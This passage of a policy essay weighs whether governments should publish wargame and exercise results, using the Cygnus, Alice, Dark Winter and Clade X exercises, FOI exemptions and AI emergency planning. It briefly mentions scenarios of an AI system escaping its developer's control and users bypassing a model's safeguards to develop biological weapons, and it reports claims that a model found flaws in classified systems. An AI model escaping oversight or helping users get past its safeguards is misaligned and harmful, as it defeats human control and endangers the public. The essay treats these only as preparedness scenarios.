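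The department had to explain the delay to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the Act. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2020), dated 21 September, concerns a request from an unnamed person. The department cited section 35, which exempts information about the formulation of government policy. A department that relies on section 35 must also weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in disclosure, and this one said it needed more time to do so. When the ICO pressed it, the department replied that it was waiting for the health secretary's opinion and that the matter was extremely sensitive because it related to leaked material. The department did not claim in either answer that the findings would endanger anyone.

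The Commissioner accepted that the pandemic justified some delay but found that the department had taken too long. The Act did not require the health secretary to approve the reply personally. If a department could wait until its minister found the time, ministers would have a "pocket veto" over any request they found inconvenient. The Commissioner gave the department 35 days to release the report or formally refuse, so the order did not compel publication. The regulator separately gave the department 20 working days to answer Qureshi.

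Matt Hancock, Hunt's successor as health secretary, published the report on 20 October 2020 as an annex to *UK pandemic preparedness* (2020). Qureshi and Greene replied that this was the document *The Guardian* had published in May. They said they believed that separate reports existed on triage and emergency powers (Leigh Day, 2020, *Response to announcement of publication of Cygnus Report*). Qureshi dropped his court case the next month (Dyer, 2020, *Report of UK's pandemic preparedness leaves questions unanswered, says doctor*), but he kept asking for documents. Churchill, a health minister, told Parliament that the government had published the complete report of the exercise (Churchill, 2021, *Exercise Cygnus*).

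Churchill may have been right about the report, but the campaigners were right that there were other documents to find. NHS England had written two briefing papers after the exercise, one on hospital surge and triage and one on social care. The health department tried to withhold both under section 36, which exempts information if disclosing it would prejudice the conduct of public affairs. The ICO's *Department of Health and Social Care* (2021) records that the exemption applied but that the department had to disclose the papers anyway. The department released them in July 2021, more than a year after the first wave.

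Qureshi had less success with the records of the simulated COBR and local meetings. The Cabinet Office argued that participants needed to test plans candidly, without fearing public discussion of their decisions in a made-up situation. It also cited national security. Leigh Day replied that the purpose of the exercise was to find faults, that senior officials should be able to withstand scrutiny, and that the Cabinet Office could remove individuals' names. In *Cabinet Office (Central Government)* (2021), the Commissioner sided with the Cabinet Office under section 35. The Commissioner therefore ordered the release of plans that affected patients but allowed the government to keep the players' deliberations private. This is close to the document-by-document approach that exercise planners already use.

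### Exercise Alice and Crimson Contagion

In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, British officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice, a one-day tabletop exercise on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a highly lethal disease. In the scenario, three patients arrived in hospital with symptoms, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. The participants came mainly from the health department, Public Health England and NHS England, and Wales and Scotland sent observers.

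Participants in the exercise discussed South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak, when the authorities quarantined about 17,000 people and screened travellers' temperatures at the border. They also debated whether Britain should force exposed people into quarantine or ask them to isolate at home. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a test for the virus with a plan to scale up its use, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

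The government withheld the report on grounds of national security until October 2021, when it released a partly redacted copy. Putting a document online does not ensure that it reaches the organisations that could use it. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, told the Inquiry that it learned of Alice only in autumn 2022.

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercise from January to August 2019. Twelve states, many federal departments and several private organisations took part. In the scenario, about 30 tourists brought a new influenza virus back from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The simulated pandemic infected 110 million Americans, put 7.7 million in hospital and killed 586,000.

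A draft report dated October 2019 listed problems that would have concerned governors and hospital managers. Federal agencies disagreed about which of them was in charge, and states did not know how to request supplies. The country could not manufacture enough masks and ventilators, and the federal government lacked the money to respond to a severe influenza pandemic. The public learned of the findings on 19 March 2020, when *The New York Times* reported them.

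| Exercise | Took part or received the findings before COVID-19 | Did not have them | First available to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus | Ministers; health officials; devolved governments; local resilience forums that took part | Local Government Association; Royal College of Nursing; private care home providers | May 2020 (leak); October 2020 (official) |
| Alice | Health department; Public Health England; NHS England; Welsh and Scottish observers | Local government | October 2021, partly redacted |
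| Crimson Contagion | Federal departments; 12 states; participating private organisations | The general public | March 2020 (press) |

Secrecy probably made less difference in the American case than the dates suggest, because the draft was only about three months old when COVID-19 appeared. Prompt publication might have helped states settle how to request supplies, but it would not have left enough time to build a mask industry by January.

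### An influenza exercise before a coronavirus pandemic

Publishing the Cygnus report at once could not have given Britain a plan for COVID-19. When Hancock released the report, he told Parliament that the exercise's designers had not meant it to cover other kinds of pandemic or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 20th October 2020*, 2020).

Hallett calls the narrow focus on one influenza scenario a fundamental flaw. Because the exercise began in week seven, when the virus was already everywhere, participants could not practise stopping it. She found that before 2020, no exercise in the UK had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown.

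Alice involved a more relevant virus than Cygnus but a much smaller outbreak. An official who read both reports could have asked what would happen if a disease like the one in Alice spread as widely as the one in Cygnus. Hallett found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England asked how the country might slow or halt such a disease. Both bodies had taken part in both exercises, so secrecy can't explain why they didn't ask. Secrecy did prevent outside epidemiologists from asking, though they might not have done so anyway, since many outside experts also thought of influenza as the main threat.

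In February 2017, ministers on a sub-committee of the National Security Council agreed that officials should plan for pandemics with different characteristics, study whether people outside essential services should stay at home, and consider more radical ways of controlling transmission. The government set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board the next month to follow up Cygnus, but the board left all three out of its work plan.

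### Findings that the government had and did not use

The board's history is the strongest evidence against blaming secrecy alone. Its members knew Cygnus's findings, had the authority to act and had set a deadline of 2018. By August 2017, the official in charge of civil emergencies was warning that the programme lacked resources. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the ministerial sub-committee above it did not meet after February 2017. Hancock told the Inquiry that the arrangements had reassured him because he believed a properly resourced structure was dealing with the problem.

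In October 2020, the government said it had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. Hancock said the follow-up work had sped up the response and saved lives. The government's best example was a draft Pandemic Influenza Bill, which officials adapted into the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. The bill was a real success, because Cygnus had exposed a need for emergency legislation and officials had a draft ready when they needed it, without any public pressure.

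However, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020, according to the government's own progress table, which Hallett cites. The unfinished work included the review of the 2011 strategy and plans to expand health and social care. The table, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has released, still lists the single concept of operations as future work, more than three years after Public Health England asked for it.

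Former ministers explained that officials had moved from pandemic planning to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Michael Gove agreed. The Inquiry also heard that the work had improved the government's knowledge of supply chains and its stocks of critical medicines. Hallett acknowledged these benefits but concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway.

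The follow-up to Alice was no better. The health department was responsible for assigning the exercise's 12 actions but did not assign them. Sir Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior civil servant, accepted at the Inquiry that officials had not completed all of them. Nobody wrote the briefing paper on South Korea, and officials suspended separate work on quarantine in East Asia when they reviewed their workload. In September 2020, the department conceded internally that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had better understood how Asian countries responded. South Korea's response to MERS was not a British secret, and the department needed only to assign someone to study it.

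This had also happened before Cygnus. Hallett found that exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly exposed the same gaps in testing, contact tracing, isolation, border controls and surge capacity. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, examined Cygnus and a 2007 exercise called Winter Willow. City A.M.'s *Government 'did not act on warnings' from pre-Covid pandemic simulations, says audit* reports that both exercises had revealed the need for better coordinated plans and the difficulties of extensive homeworking, but that the Cabinet Office's plans had not fixed either problem.

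Publishing the Cygnus report in 2017 would have let members of Parliament ask what the government was doing about it, but it would not have told them a year later that the readiness board had stopped meeting. They would have needed an action plan and regular progress reports to learn that. The Inquiry later recommended publishing action plans as well as exercise reports. Qureshi's campaign later obtained reports of other exercises, and it complains on its website, Cygnus Reports, that most of them rarely attached specific objectives to their lessons. Outsiders can't easily show that a department has failed to act on a lesson that vague.

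### Findings that others never received

Secrecy could have caused deaths only if someone who lacked the findings could have used them in time. Local government may have been in that position. Mark Lloyd, the Local Government Association's chief executive, told the Inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning. Peters, reporting his evidence in *Lloyd*, went too far in writing that central government had kept the lessons of Cygnus secret from the sector. Councils belong to the local resilience forums, eight of which took part in the exercise, and the report's distribution list included all the forums. But the association had no copy until it obtained one through another body's lawsuit in 2020. With an earlier copy, it could have passed the findings to councils whose forums had overlooked them.

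Lloyd's claim is harder to assess. He was speaking with hindsight, and councils could not have built a national testing system on their own. They might have arranged support for people who had to isolate, or discussed with care homes how to separate infected residents, although many councils would have needed money they didn't have.

Hospital doctors are another group the secrecy may have harmed. Qureshi describes the triage paper released in 2021 as a carefully considered plan, most of which would have applied to any respiratory virus. In Leigh Day's *Exercise Cygnus documents finally disclosed following ICO complaint* (2021), he accuses the government of withholding it from front-line staff when COVID-19 overwhelmed them. A doctor who must choose between patients would clearly be better off with an agreed method. It is much less clear how many lives were at stake, because that depends on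 how often hospitals had to make such choices and whether the paper would have changed them. The harm in this case came from withholding the plan during the emergency, so publishing it in April 2020, when Qureshi first asked for the Cygnus findings, could still have helped.

The claim that secrecy led to deaths is most plausible for care homes. The NHS planned to send hospital patients into social care, but private providers had no access to the report that cast doubt on the sector's ability to cope. The social care paper also left out the risk that discharged patients would spread infection in care homes, according to Qureshi, and suggested putting extra beds in each room. A care home manager would probably have noticed that omission, and providers could have objected to the plan before it was needed, though reading the report would not have helped them fill the sector's roughly 90,000 vacancies.

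Hallett lists lack of openness as a possible cause of the government's inaction, after scarce resources, bureaucracy and poor institutional memory. She says only that wider publication "may have triggered comment and response from others". The documents do not support an estimate of how many deaths that response would have prevented.

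## Would publishing results lead governments to decide sooner?

The argument for publishing exercise results is that outside pressure would make ministers decide sooner. An exercise exposes a decision that nobody has made, such as, in Exercise Heron, who may order hospital systems offline. If the organisers publish that finding, someone outside government, perhaps a legislator or a hospital association, would press ministers for an answer. Ministers would then make the decision and fund it before a real attack forces them to improvise.

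Each step depends on a condition that may not hold. The gap has to exist in the real world, not only in the scenario. The report has to say which decision is missing and who should make it, because a warning that a country is "unprepared" gives a legislator nothing specific to ask about. The outsider needs some power over the government, such as a vote on its budget, and the patience to keep asking after press coverage fades. Ministers also need legal power, money and time. If each of these four conditions had a 75% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only about a third of the time. Publication could therefore be worthwhile even if it usually failed to speed up a decision.

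Nobody seems to have made this argument at length for AI exercises. It comes from emergency planning, where the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended publishing exercise reports and action plans. In *Can wargaming help governments prepare?*, Zwarts and Palicka, two wargamers at RAND Europe, come close to making the argument. They think exercises can offer the public, as well as policymakers, "a structured way to debate difficult choices" before they arise, but they don't ask governments to release results. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government hold regular emergency drills, but none of its ten recommendations is to publish the results.

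### Pressure to fix known gaps

A minister can postpone an awkward decision with little political risk while nobody outside the department knows it is pending. Publishing wargame results raises that risk, because critics could quote the report after a disaster, and the minister knows this when deciding whether to wait.

One of the first decisions in an AI crisis is who declares an emergency, and on what evidence. Wasil and colleagues considered how the US government would cope if an AI system escaped its developer's control, a foreign actor stole a powerful model's parameters, or users bypassed a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They asked the government to clarify which agency is responsible for what and to define what would trigger its emergency plans. Officials can easily agree with such advice and do nothing. They would find it harder to ignore a published exercise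 in which, for example, three agencies each waited a day for another to declare the emergency. A parliamentary committee could then ask the head of government to decide which of the three should declare it.

Governments also have to decide who may order a developer to withdraw a model. If the developer controls access, a law could give that power to a minister or a regulator, and legislators who read in the published results that no one has it could propose such a law. A government under pressure to act might announce such a power even though it would have no effect on an open-weight model, so whoever publishes the results would have to specify whether the players faced one.

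Public pressure probably works best on decisions that need a law or a named official but little money. It is less likely to produce spare hospital beds or backup computer systems, because a government has to keep paying for those long after people have forgotten the report.

### Warning those who were not in the room

Some people can act on a finding without waiting for the government. A hospital manager who reads that nobody would issue a shutdown order in Heron can write a rule for when the hospital disconnects its own booking system, and keep a paper list of the next day's appointments. A bank can decide which payments its staff would process by hand. A network operator can find out whom to call at an AI company at night. The officials in the FlowGPT exercises thought that the most exposed organisations needed this sort of specific, practical information.

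Organisers often overlook the people who would need the results. Donald Henderson, the epidemiologist who led the eradication of smallpox, recalled that US meetings on emergency preparedness in the 1990s included police, firefighters and arms control specialists but nobody from a hospital or a health department. He was speaking to Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school, which also reports that the university's medical centre, acting by itself, stockpiled antibiotics and prepared a quarantine facility for 300 patients. The centre's leaders were reacting to the terrorist attacks of September 2001, not to a published exercise.

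The government also needs information from AI companies. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, that private firms hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Wasil and colleagues propose regular government interviews with AI company employees, auditors stationed inside the companies, and a hotline whose staff would recognise an AI emergency. In their loss-of-control scenario, worried employees don't know whom to contact.

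An exercise could help legislators decide which facts companies must disclose. Suppose the players lost a day because they didn't know how many customers were running a faulty model. A law could then require developers to give the government that number within hours. Companies would find this harder to resist than a general demand for "transparency" because the exercise would have given a clear example of why the number matters.

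### Correction by outside experts

Officials may learn the wrong lesson from a game if its designers made a bad assumption. Outside experts can catch the mistake if the organisers publish the assumptions along with the conclusions.

Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack on the United States in June 2001. Lakoff explains in *Unprepared*, a study of how governments plan for health emergencies, that its designers examined 34 European outbreaks and based the game's rate of transmission on one in Yugoslavia in 1972. They chose that rate because it would produce a crisis that kept growing, though they did not think it was the most likely. The players had 12 million doses of vaccine, and no decision available to them could have averted disaster.

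The same year, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a less alarming model in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001). They assumed that the initial release infected 100 people and that each infected three others. In their example, quarantine and vaccination together ended the outbreak after a year and about 4,200 cases. They concluded that 40 million doses of vaccine should be enough. Dark Winter's designers had started with 3,000 infected people, according to CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response*. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* mentions data suggesting that a victim could infect 10 to 20 others.

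Nothing indicates that Meltzer and colleagues wrote their paper in reply to the exercise, and they may have been wrong. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a later review of outbreaks in Europe and North America, describes the transmission rate as a key factor that can be difficult to estimate. But anyone who compared their assumptions with those in Dark Winter could see that much of the exercise's catastrophe came from its designers' choices.

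Experts also disagreed about the vaccine shortage at the centre of the game. In November 2001, the US health department (HHS, 2001) counted 15.4 million old doses that were still potent and reported early evidence that diluting them could stretch the supply to at least 77 million doses. Pitt Med later stated that age and poor storage had made most of the old stock useless. Publishing the game's assumptions let people who knew about vaccines join this dispute, but did not settle it.

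An AI exercise would contain similar assumptions. For example, the attacks might stop as soon as players withdraw a model. An engineer might point out that copies would remain on customers' own machines. A hospital pharmacist might add that the same model checks prescriptions, so withdrawing it would create a second emergency. It would help ministers to hear both objections before they decide who may order a withdrawal.

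### Choices that officials should not make alone

Technical knowledge cannot settle crisis decisions about whose interests come first. Randall Larsen, who helped design Dark Winter, said in Recoil Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter* that the exercise raised the question of who gets a limited supply of vaccine. The governor of Oklahoma, playing himself, asked for enough to cover all 3.5 million residents of his state within 72 hours. This was reasonable for the governor of the state under attack, but alarming for everyone else because it would have used 29 per cent of the national supply on little more than one per cent of the population.

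An AI-enabled attack could force a similar choice if engineers could restore only a few systems a day. Officials would have to decide the order in which to restore hospitals, payment systems, power companies and benefit offices, or choose between a capital city and a poorer region. They might also have to decide whether to withdraw a model that criminals are misusing but many small clinics depend on. A published scenario would let voters, patients and local councils argue about these priorities while there is still time to change them.

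Zwarts and Palicka suggest doing this by showing decision-makers which options members of the public chose in the same game. In a RAND Europe game about AI in healthcare, players had to choose strict, moderate or minimal regulation and typically agreed within minutes. A panel of citizens could play such a game in an afternoon.

Agreement on whose hospital waits may be much harder to reach. Public debate could even delay the decision, because a minister who might have quietly approved a priority list would have to disappoint some people publicly. Supporters of publication have to accept some delay in return for a list that people are more likely to respect in an emergency. The delay matters less if the debate happens years before the crisis, but few people may pay attention that early.

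### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House are more pessimistic about politics, arguing that competition between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the power of private companies make binding global rules on AI nearly impossible at present. A crisis might briefly make such rules possible, but governments would then have little time to negotiate them. The paper therefore recommends writing "off-the-shelf" agreements now and adopting them when the opportunity comes.

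One example is a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The United States led the drafting of an amendment years before enough countries were ready to support it, and governments could act relatively quickly when they reached agreement in Kigali in 2016.

An AI agreement of this type would need a settled core covering its scope, main obligations, technical terms, and general approach to compliance. The rest should be modular, so that governments could choose the parts that suit a particular crisis, such as a financial collapse or an AI-enabled biological attack. Existing bodies should be able to enforce the agreement without waiting for a new organisation. The drafters would also agree on "red lines", which are levels or types of risk that would trigger particular measures when an AI system or its users crossed them.

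Wilkinson and colleagues want national emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance. Officials could then demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions on AI systems, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. Developers would build in ways to pause a model, and AI safety institutes, which mostly test models and give advice, would get a formal role in crisis response. Such a law would settle many of the questions the exercises leave open about who declares an emergency, who may suspend a model and what companies must tell the state.

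Published exercises could improve these drafts. A lawyer drafting a trigger may not notice that it depends on a figure only the developer has, but players who wait two days for it during an exercise will. If they publish what happened, drafters in other countries can avoid the same mistake. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend exercises, mainly to practise explaining a crisis and cooperating across borders, and they want organisers to use lessons that others have shared.

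Their historical argument also challenges the case for publication. They maintain that durable international rules have rarely come from foresight alone, and cite the agreements on nuclear safety after Chernobyl and on banking after the 2007–08 financial crisis. If they are right, a published report will seldom persuade rival governments to sign anything before a catastrophe, though it could shorten the negotiations afterwards. A single government could also use the report to name a responsible official or change its own law without China's or America's consent. The Kigali example is more encouraging than the rest of their history, because the draft became useful when political opinion shifted, without a sudden disaster.

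### What followed four public exercises

Advocates make their boldest claims about Dark Winter. Tara O'Toole, one of its designers, told Pitt Med that it was meant to shock influential people in Washington and had "succeeded magnificently". Journalists from NBC, CBS, the BBC and *The New York Times* took part. Sam Nunn, a former senator who had played the President, testified to Congress a month after the exercise. In September 2001, O'Toole and others briefed Vice President Dick Cheney, and the government ordered new vaccine within the week, according to Pitt Med.

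HHS's chronology supports a smaller claim. The CDC had already ordered 40 million doses from the company Acambis in September 2000, nine months before the exercise. In September 2001, Acambis agreed to increase the order to 54 million and deliver it by late 2002 instead of 2004. The Los Angeles Times reported that the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, had instigated the meetings that led to faster delivery. The much larger order, for 155 million doses at about $428 million, came on 28 November. CNN's *Acambis wins smallpox order* (2001) linked it to the hijackings of 11 September and five deaths from anthrax.

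HHS lists no new order in the seven weeks between Nunn's testimony and the hijackings. Seven weeks is a short time in government purchasing, but the lack of an order suggests that publicity alone had not made the matter urgent. The exercise probably helped frightened officials see what they lacked. It may have influenced how much they bought, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the attacks. Cheney asked for a briefing after watching the videotapes, and an unpublished exercise could have reached him the same way if someone had told him about it.

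The government may also have bought the wrong amount of vaccine. It aimed for 286 million doses, enough for every American, although Meltzer and colleagues thought 40 million should suffice. The CDC planned to vaccinate mainly the contacts of infected people, not the whole population. Thompson had other reasons for a large stockpile, including deterring an attack, so the purchase may have been sensible. But an exercise designed to end in disaster can lead officials to decide sooner without helping them choose the right response.

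Dark Winter more plausibly influenced later exercises. John Hamre, who conceived it, told Congress that the country would need many more exercises. Lakoff records that the government later paid for a nationwide programme of public health exercises, which RAND ran for the CDC. But this programme was part of a rapid increase in spending on biological defence after the attacks.

Cyber ShockWave was even more public. In February 2010, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, asked former senior officials to play the President's advisers for four hours, and CNN later broadcast parts of the game. In the scenario, malicious software spread through mobile phones, more than 60 million phones stopped working, and 40 million people in the eastern United States lost power. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security who played the national security adviser, concluded that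 the government needed clear responsibility for tracking a cyberattack, a way to make decisions below Cabinet level, and an easier process for working with private companies.

Those lessons gave Congress something specific to ask about, but there is no good evidence that the broadcast led to a particular law or order. Many officials and companies were already working on cybersecurity, so later reforms can't simply be credited to the game. Fifteen years later, players in RAND's robot insurgency exercises saw much the same difficulty in acting through private firms, and still doubted that the government could get companies to shut down dangerous machines.

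Governments had 20 months before COVID-19 to act on the lessons of Clade X, a pandemic exercise that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held in May 2018. About 150 invited guests watched a simulated response to an engineered respiratory virus that eventually killed 900 million people in the scenario. *Two decades of pandemic war games failed to account for Donald Trump* (*Nature*, 2020) reports that medical supplies ran short, federal and state leaders contradicted one another, and travel bans failed because half of the infected people had few or no symptoms. The center says it shared the lessons broadly. *6 ways countries can prepare for the next infectious disease pandemic* (World Economic Forum, 2018), an article on the exercise, warned that even the wealthiest countries had largely ignored the most extreme pandemics.

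Clade X is a fairer test than Dark Winter because no attack followed within weeks that could also explain a change in policy. No major change in American policy can be clearly credited to Clade X, and the government's own Crimson Contagion exercise showed confusion about supplies and authority the next year. Some officials may have prepared better because of Clade X without saying so, but not enough to prevent the same problems in 2020.

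Event 201 came too late to be much of a test. Academics, government officials and business leaders met in New York in October 2019 to discuss a fictional new coronavirus that passed from bats to pigs to farmers in Brazil and killed 65 million people within 18 months. An organiser, Ryan Morhard, wanted leaders to confront the human and economic cost of a global outbreak, according to the copy of *Nature*'s article published by INGSA, a network of government science advisers. China reported the outbreak in Wuhan two months later. No government could have built up vaccine production or hospital capacity in that time. The emergency measures of 2020 don't show that the exercise had an effect either, since the pandemic itself was reason enough for them.

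### Published warnings that governments ignored

Opponents of publication can cite this history. The scenarios had predicted leaky travel bans, a scramble for vaccines and quarrels between state and federal leaders, as Scientific American noted when it reprinted the *Nature* article. Event 201 was one of dozens of simulations and evaluations over two decades that exposed similar gaps. Many of these warnings were public, yet the United States still responded badly to COVID-19. On this view, governments fail to prepare because preparation is expensive and may never prove useful, and another public report would not change that.

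Supporters of publication can reply that secret warnings were no more effective. British ministers and officials had the full findings of Exercise Cygnus but did not finish acting on most of them. The failure to act on public exercises therefore shows that publication is not enough by itself, but not that secrecy would have worked. The four public exercises were also a weaker form of publication than supporters now want, because private organisations ran them, often with former officials as players, and could not commit serving ministers to an action plan.

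That reply is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. A proper test would compare how long officials took to close similar gaps found in published and unpublished government exercises. Advocates of publication can cite the vaccine order after Dark Winter, and sceptics can cite the silence after Clade X, but neither case isolates the effect of publication.

The objection is weakest where readers, such as hospital managers, can protect themselves without waiting for a ministry.

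## Why do governments usually keep exercise results secret?

In May 2020, a member of Parliament asked whether the British health department planned to publish the findings of Exercise Cygnus. Jo Churchill, a health minister, replied that the department "does not routinely publish reports on exercises", but did not say why. Governments do have reasons for secrecy, some of them good, but officials often withhold a whole report when those reasons apply to only a few pages.

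### Legal grounds for refusal

In Britain and the United States, anyone can ask a public body for a document, and the body must release it unless an exemption applies. Five exemptions in the UK Freedom of Information Act apply particularly well to exercise reports.

| Ground | UK provision | What the public body must show | Nearest US exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Section 24 | Withholding is reasonably necessary to protect national security | Exemption 1, for properly classified material |
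| Defence | Section 26 | Release would be likely to harm the country's defence or its armed forces | Exemption 1 |
| International relations | Section 27 | Release would be likely to harm relations with another state or an international body | Exemption 1 |
| Formulation of policy | Section 35 | The document relates to making or reviewing policy | Exemption 5, for internal deliberations |
| Conduct of public affairs | Section 36 | A minister or other authorised person reasonably believes that release would be likely to do harm | Exemption 5, in part |

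Section 35 is the easiest to invoke because it covers a class of documents, so a department does not have to show that release would cause harm. It applies to reviews of existing policy as well as new ideas, but not to carrying out a policy already in force. When the Cabinet Office withheld the minutes of Cygnus's simulated crisis meetings, the ICO accepted that the exercise had tested whether plans needed to change and so counted as policy development. It also treated the minutes as genuine ministerial communications, even though the pandemic was imaginary.

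National security is harder to prove, because the ICO's guidance requires a clear basis for expecting harm, not just a connection to national security. Public Health England at first relied on this exemption to reject Qureshi's request for information about its pandemic exercises, then told him it no longer applied, The Independent reported. The agency released most of the material but kept citing national security for the rest. In *Public Health England* (2021), a decision dated 15 September, the ICO found that the agency had not shown that the exemption applied. The withheld material included the report of Exercise Typhon, a 2017 rehearsal for an outbreak of Lassa fever, according to Leigh Day's *Coronavirus simulation report Exercise Alice among seven released after campaign* (2021).

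A requester who defeats one exemption may face another. The ICO noted in a separate case that a public authority may change the exemptions it relies on even while the Commissioner is investigating. Cygnus Reports' *A Timeline of Political Evasion* says that the health department first refused the campaign's request under section 12, which concerns the cost of answering, and later cited section 35.

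All five exemptions in the table are subject to the public interest test, which means that even when one applies, the public body may withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, it must disclose. Some other exemptions are absolute, so the test does not apply. The most important of these for AI exercises is section 23, which covers information that comes from or relates to the security and intelligence agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so a ministry could withhold the centre's contribution to an exercise like Heron without weighing the public interest.

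American agencies apply the specific exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act rather than a general public interest test. Under Exemption 1, they may withhold information that the government has properly classified. Exemption 5 protects, among other things, advice and debate that preceded a decision. Since 2016, an agency has had to foresee actual harm before using Exemption 5, and the exemption has not covered deliberations in records that are 25 years old or more. The agency must still release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

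### Unrepaired weaknesses and the Mythos tests

The most persuasive reason for secrecy is that an exercise may reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. If Heron's organisers published which hospitals take longest to restore their systems, criminals would know which ones to attack first. The same applies to technical tests, and in June 2026 one led to a public dispute about how much the US government should disclose.

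At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Later that month, an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, in tests that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran together. The official said this did not mean that the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

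This was a technical test of what a model could find in computer systems, not a wargame in which players had to decide how the government should respond. But the agencies faced the same choice about publication as the organisers of a wargame would. They had an excellent reason to withhold the names of the systems and the flaws. It is less clear why they could not say whether Warner's account was accurate. Finding a flaw is very different from breaking into a system, and the public had to choose between a senator's second-hand statement and an anonymous correction.

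After Warner spoke, the NSA could have said which of the two accounts was right and whether repairs were under way, without identifying any system. An intelligence officer might answer that confirming even the number of vulnerable systems would encourage foreign hackers to try to break in, but that argument would have been stronger before Warner spoke.

This kind of secrecy should become unnecessary once the weakness is fixed. But a department can prolong the need for secrecy by doing nothing, and most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus had still not been fully acted on when COVID-19 arrived. A department that keeps a weakness secret therefore needs a deadline for fixing it and an outsider who can check whether it met the deadline.

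### Classified inputs and Silent Horizon

Military games often use secret information about weapons, plans or an adversary's forces. Readers might be able to infer this information from the results, so a report may have to stay secret even if its conclusions seem harmless. For example, if a fleet in a game always turns back at the same distance from a coast, a careful reader could estimate the range of a missile.

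The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the drawbacks of this secrecy in a review covering more than 50 organisations. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) describes US defence wargames as usually classified and typically held in secure facilities. Officials told GAO that outside organisations running these games sometimes could not see the classified information they needed, which made the games less realistic and could lead participants to the wrong conclusions.

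Defence organisations also had trouble learning from one another's games. The Pentagon set up a central repository of wargames in 2015, but it could hold nothing classified above "secret", and most organisations did not have to contribute to it. Several officials who worked on wargames had never heard of it, and others thought it had closed. GAO found that some results were never recorded and others never left the organisation that produced them, so the designers of a new game could not be sure whether a colleague had already studied the same problem.

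Classification was only partly to blame. The armed services also used separate computer systems and had no common rules for reporting results. The Pentagon accepted all ten of the GAO's recommendations in 2023. By December 2025, according to the GAO, it had given no update on the three about sharing wargame data and keeping a common calendar. These problems arose among officials on the same side, many of whom had security clearances. An AI governance body that classifies its exercises by default could expect similar trouble, especially if the engineers it needs work for private companies and have no clearance.

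The CIA's Silent Horizon exercise shows how little outsiders may learn about a secret game. In May 2005, about 75 people, mostly from the CIA, met for three days in Charlottesville, Virginia, to respond to a simulated cyberattack on the United States. In the scenario, set five years in the future, the attackers were a fictional alliance of anti-American groups that included anti-globalisation hackers. The CIA did not publish its findings, and the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Conducts a Cyber-War Exercise* relied on participants who spoke anonymously because the agency had asked them not to reveal details.

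The CIA may have had to protect intelligence about real hackers or conceal what its own staff could do against them. But Congress could have discussed, without that information, how likely an electronic attack was to have effects on the scale of those of 11 September 2001. The exercise assumed such an attack, while US counterterrorism experts were assuring the public that such effects were highly unlikely. Both positions may have been reasonable, since planners often rehearse unlikely disasters. The CIA could have published a short summary of whether the players had found grounds to change the experts' assessment.

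Cyber Storm, a government exercise held the next year, became much better known. The Associated Press obtained hundreds of pages about it. History of Information's *The "Cyber Storm" War Game* describes the files as heavily censored, but readers still learned that the scenario included the shutdown of airport control towers in Philadelphia and Chicago and an attack on water utilities in Los Angeles. The release shows that officials could disclose parts of a national cyber exercise while withholding the material they considered sensitive, though it doesn't prove that the CIA could have disclosed as much about Silent Horizon.

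### Candour and non-attribution

Players may have to consider options they would never support in public. In a severe pandemic exercise, a minister might ask what would happen if hospitals turned away everyone over a certain age. If a newspaper printed the question, readers might mistake it for government policy, and a minister in a later exercise would be less likely to ask it.

The Cabinet Office used a version of this argument to defend the secrecy of Cygnus's minutes. It acknowledged that disclosure would not stop ministers from doing their jobs, but feared it would lead them to give "undue focus" to presentation. It also thought that the local bodies that had sent reports to the simulated meetings would participate less effectively in future exercises. The requester replied that much other information about Cygnus had been released without seeming to silence anyone.

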